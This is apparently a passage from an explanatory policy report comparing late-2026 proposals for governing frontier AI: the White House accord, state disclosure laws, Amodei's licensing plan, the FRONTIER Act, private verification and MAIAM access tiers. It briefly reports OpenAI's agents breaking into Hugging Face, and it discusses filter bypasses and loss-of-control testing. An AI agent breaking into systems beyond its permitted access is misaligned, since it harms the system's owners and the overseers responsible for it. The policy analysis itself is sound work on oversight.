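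| Access tiers run by a regulator | A public safety institute or standards body | An independent evaluation body | The regulator, by limiting who gets the model | Unclear |

In the proposals that clearly include an appeal, the developer is the one who can appeal. A hospital that can't get a model has no comparable right, and neither does a town whose water supply might be attacked with the model's help.

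### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for all artificial intelligence.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor then checks independently. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

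Under the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders, auditors assess only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company intends its filter to stop half of all requests for help with hacking, and the filter stops half, the company passes. To call the model unsafe, an auditor would need an outside standard, but the signatories promised only to meet regularly and write standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so readers may be unable to compare different companies' audits.

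Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to CNA, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls and "will aim" to have the directors' committee meet. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against.

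The accord's main advantage is speed. Six competitors signed it less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The directors' committee could also matter, because directors who have received a written warning will find it hard to claim later that they didn't know. But the accord doesn't make it illegal for a company to ignore its auditor. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

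A task force called the Super Intelligence Force follows up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and he and the national cyber director run its working group on the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, so if the companies meet their January deadline at the last minute, the Force will have 12 days to see how the new controls work.

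At its first official meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. It is setting up a system for companies to report break-ins, jailbreaks and similar incidents. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but there is no new legal penalty for it. Companies may still take the warning seriously because of the June order against Anthropic.

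### What the states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a plan for a federal law, would go further by requiring developers to work regularly with independent evaluators.

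Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in early 2026. Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied the company's plan, describes all three as transparency laws and presents a power to block releases as the next step. If that description is right, none of the three lets a state stop a release.

New York nearly gained such a power. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in 2025, would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators then agreed on changes that made the act similar to California's and appear to have removed the ban. Under the original ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, without needing a license, and the state could have gone to court if it disagreed.

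Disclosure laws have some force because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. California can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about 26 minutes, so it could afford to release a model that breaks its own rules, although the bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, should control AI because it is central to national security and foreign relations. A single federal law would also spare developers from meeting fifty sets of rules. The danger is that Congress might replace state laws with something weaker. Anthropic wants a federal law to override state rules only on the specific safety functions the law covers.

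### Licensing with a power to block

Until 2026 Anthropic argued mainly for transparency. Amodei explains that a law written before the dangers were clear might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Mythos Preview made the dangers clear enough to regulate, and he now compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe.

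His plan has three steps:

1. **Coverage.** Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.
2. **Testing.** A government agency, or a private organisation that the government has approved and inspects, tests the model for four risks. These are hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
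3. **Decision.** The government can block the release, or reverse it, if the tests show an unacceptable level of any of these risks.

The list of risks is meant to stop officials from using safety as a pretext, for example to block a model because they dislike its answers about an election. But the fourth risk is broad, since any good programming model speeds up AI research to some extent. An official who wanted to delay a particular company could probably cite it. Amodei wants protection against such favouritism, but his essay includes no deadline for a decision and no procedure for an appeal.

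On 30 November Amodei extended the idea to models that never go on sale. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, he wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Johnson reports that Amodei considered slowing development either by limiting the computing power used for AI research or by blocking training and deployment until safeguards are ready. He prefers the second, because a company can then shorten its wait by making its model safer.

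Amodei suggested that Congress could let a federal standards centre decide when a pause is warranted. This appears to be CAISI under a new name, and it would need more independence than it had in the spring. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June, Dean Ball recounts that officials dismissed CAISI's new director within days of hiring him. Staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after the Mythos announcement. A centre that officials can silence so easily would struggle to reject a model the White House wanted released, or to approve one it wanted blocked.

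### The bills in Congress

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December. The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a political newsletter article by Amuse on X, describes how the bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have independent auditors check every year that they follow it.

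The largest companies would also have to hire verifiers, licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, to judge whether a company's framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low if followed. This goes further than the White House accord, because a company could fail even if its controls worked as planned. The verifiers would also look at models used only inside the company.

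The bill would let the government impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent. A developer could ask officials to review the order and could go to court, though a judge's power over a provisional order would be limited. Anthropic had no such procedure under the June export order.

Amuse on X, citing the *Washington Examiner*, says OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill. This fits with an OpenAI executive's statement that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. Representative Josh Gottheimer has said that outside audits alone are not enough, and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. De Mooy mentions two other bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require disclosure, independent audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about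 serious incidents.

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Johnson reports that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised in September to make AI regulation a priority if Democrats won a majority. They won one in November. Trump, who has resisted new safety rules, can veto whatever Congress passes.

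### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

A company that asks for a licensing law may be asking the government to keep out its competitors. When Amodei published his June plan, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse Anthropic of trying "to lock in its own dominance". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for his latest proposals.

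Amuse on X illustrates the objection by comparing AI testing to bridge inspection. If only three firms can inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and a rejected engineer never learns why, the shortage has the same effect as a ban. Suppose three approved firms can each assess four AI models a year, and developers submit 20. After a year, eight models are still waiting, and the last will wait about eight more months. A company with other products can survive the delay, but a start-up with one model may run out of money.

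Fixed costs also favour large companies. If testing costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion.

Anthropic's plan would exempt small developers, as supporters of licensing can point out, but the exemption would not cover the competitors that matter most. A new company that spent $1.2 billion on research would fall under the rules before it had sold anything, and only a company with that kind of money is likely to catch up with Anthropic.

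The FRONTIER Act deals with this better. A developer needs licensed verifiers only if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check each year whether there are enough verifiers and whether new ones can enter the market. Smaller developers would still need annual audits, so a shortage of auditors could hurt them.

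Another reply, from Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, is that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is decent evidence that he believes them, but weaker evidence about who would benefit, since a company in second place can also gain from a rule that slows the leader and keeps out start-ups.

Neither reply fully answers the objection, but the current arrangement also favours large companies, because they have read the White House's secret review framework and most of their smaller competitors haven't. A published licensing rule with a deadline could be easier for a start-up to deal with than a secret framework, even if it cost more to follow.

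### Private verification under public rules

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, opposes licensing but thinks companies need outside checks. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after the Mythos announcement, he argues against a body like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a medicine can go on sale.

His first reason is that the risks are too varied for one agency. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular condition, so the agency can judge whether the drug does that safely, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses to check. Amodei's list of four risks partly addresses this problem, because an agency can test for hacking without predicting everything else a model might do.

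Ball's second reason, which is harder to answer, is that both the AI industry and groups opposed to AI would put political pressure on a licensing body, and whoever won would control a technology that much of the economy depends on. The secrecy around the White House's review makes this worry understandable. In June, Ball called that review a licensing regime and complained that even the officials running it did not seem to know what a developer had to do to get approval.

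Ball also points out that delay is expensive, because a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, OpenAI's 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 used up about a tenth of it. Ball prefaced these remarks by saying they were not OpenAI's views, which suggests he has some tie to the company.

Ball wants three measures instead of a licence: a national transparency standard, government testing for threats to national security, and a network of private organisations that inspect the largest developers. The inspectors would check whether a company's claims about its safeguards are true. He names METR and Apollo Research as early examples of such organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Ball co-wrote, also recommends that outsiders assess leading companies' safety and security practices.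 Checking practices has an advantage over a single test before release because it can cover unreleased models that a company uses for its own research.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed an incentive for developers to cooperate. Those that chose to be certified by government-authorised private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, offered a similar incentive.

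This works only if developers fear the lawsuits, since a company that expects to win every case has little reason to join. One that expects to lose $100 million a year in court would pay a lot for protection. The protection could also leave victims uncompensated. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer, and the criminal would probably be unable to pay. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes the general idea but questions the role of liability and how well the scheme would work once governments treat AI as a security matter, as they have since begun to do.

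Paid verifiers may also try to please their clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage investments and were paid by the banks that sold them. A developer that chooses its own verifier could look for a lenient one. If each of five verifiers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a developer that can try them all has a 41% chance of getting a pass, compared with 10% if one verifier is chosen at random.

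Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy at some factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other people recheck some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI model's danger is much harder to measure than factory pollution, so rechecking would catch fewer mistakes, but random assignment and central payment should be just as practical.

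Anthropic's licensing plan needs the same protection, because it has developers hire their own evaluators. The FRONTIER Act includes rules on conflicts of interest. The White House accord describes the auditor as independent, but the company hires the auditor.

### Access tiers run by a regulator

Toh and Jain want a public body to decide who may use a model, whereas the other proposals mostly concern whether a developer may release it. Their MAIAM scheme has three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and offers deliberately limited models that anyone can download. Tier 2 is for research, development and ordinary business, and its users have to identify themselves as the models become more capable. Tier 3 is for models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations can use, through a service that records what they do.

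The regulator gives each model a tier from 1 to 3 on four measures: its capability (*C*), how independently it acts (*A*), how serious the consequences are in the field it is meant for (*D*), and its intended use and safety record (*S*). The highest of the four decides:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>).

This rule is cautious, because being harmless in other respects doesn't offset a model's danger in one. But each measure also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model belongs in Tier 2, and each measure has an independent 10% chance of wrongly putting it in Tier 3, the chance that at least one does so is 34%. Toh and Jain describe no procedure for correcting such a mistake.

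They would prefer an independent evaluation body to assign the tiers and an international organisation to publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical rules for the internet. Published criteria would have helped the organisations that wanted to join Project Glasswing but could not tell what Anthropic was looking for. Someone would still have to vet the applicants for Tier 3, and having a public body do this would be an improvement only if that body explained its refusals.

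Toh and Jain also express the goal mathematically. The regulator sets a maximum acceptable risk and allows the widest access that stays below it. They offer no way to measure that risk, and their curves are illustrative, so a regulator could not yet use the formula to calculate how much access to allow. They accept that restricting frontier models concentrates power, that weights leak, and that developers in some countries will publish regardless.

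### One model under two schemes

Suppose a company with $2 billion in AI revenue trains a programming model called Kestrel, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Kestrel can break into software about as well as Mythos Preview could, but its biology skills are unremarkable. It carries out long plans and stops at set points for a person's approval. The company wants to sell it to all programmers, with filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

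Under Anthropic's licensing plan, an outside evaluator has to test Kestrel because its developer is above both the training threshold and the revenue threshold. Suppose the evaluator finds that the model is dangerous without its filters, and that skilled testers get past the filters in 2% of attempts. The government then has to decide whether 2% is acceptable. If it is, every programmer can buy Kestrel; otherwise, the developer can improve the filters and try again. The plan as Amodei summarises it sets no acceptable rate, so the developer could not know in advance whether 2% would pass. OpenAI's rules for Critical models don't set a rate either.

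Under MAIAM, the regulator would score Kestrel like this:

| Measure | What the regulator finds | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Tests show a dangerous level of hacking ability | 3 |
| Autonomy | It follows long plans, but people approve each stage | 2 |
| Field | It is a general programming tool, not one built for power stations or defence | 2 |
| Use and safety | The company offers it for software development | 2 |

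The highest score is 3, so only vetted organisations can use Kestrel. The filters don't change this, because a good safety record widens access within a tier but doesn't move a model to a lower one. Most programmers couldn't use it unless the regulator treated the filtered version as a separate, less capable system. Toh and Jain give no rule for that case, although Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had shown how much depends on it.

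Under the licence, the government can order the company to withdraw Kestrel if the filters turn out to be weak, but by then thousands of strangers may have used it to attack someone. Under the tiers, the regulator knows the name of every organisation that had access. If the filters are strong, though, MAIAM has kept a useful tool from nearly everyone for little benefit.

That burden would grow as everyday models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol gained strong hacking ability. If most good programming models ended up in Tier 3, the regulator would have to vet much of the software industry or move the boundary. The regulator would have a good reason to move the boundary once attackers could download a model as capable as Kestrel.
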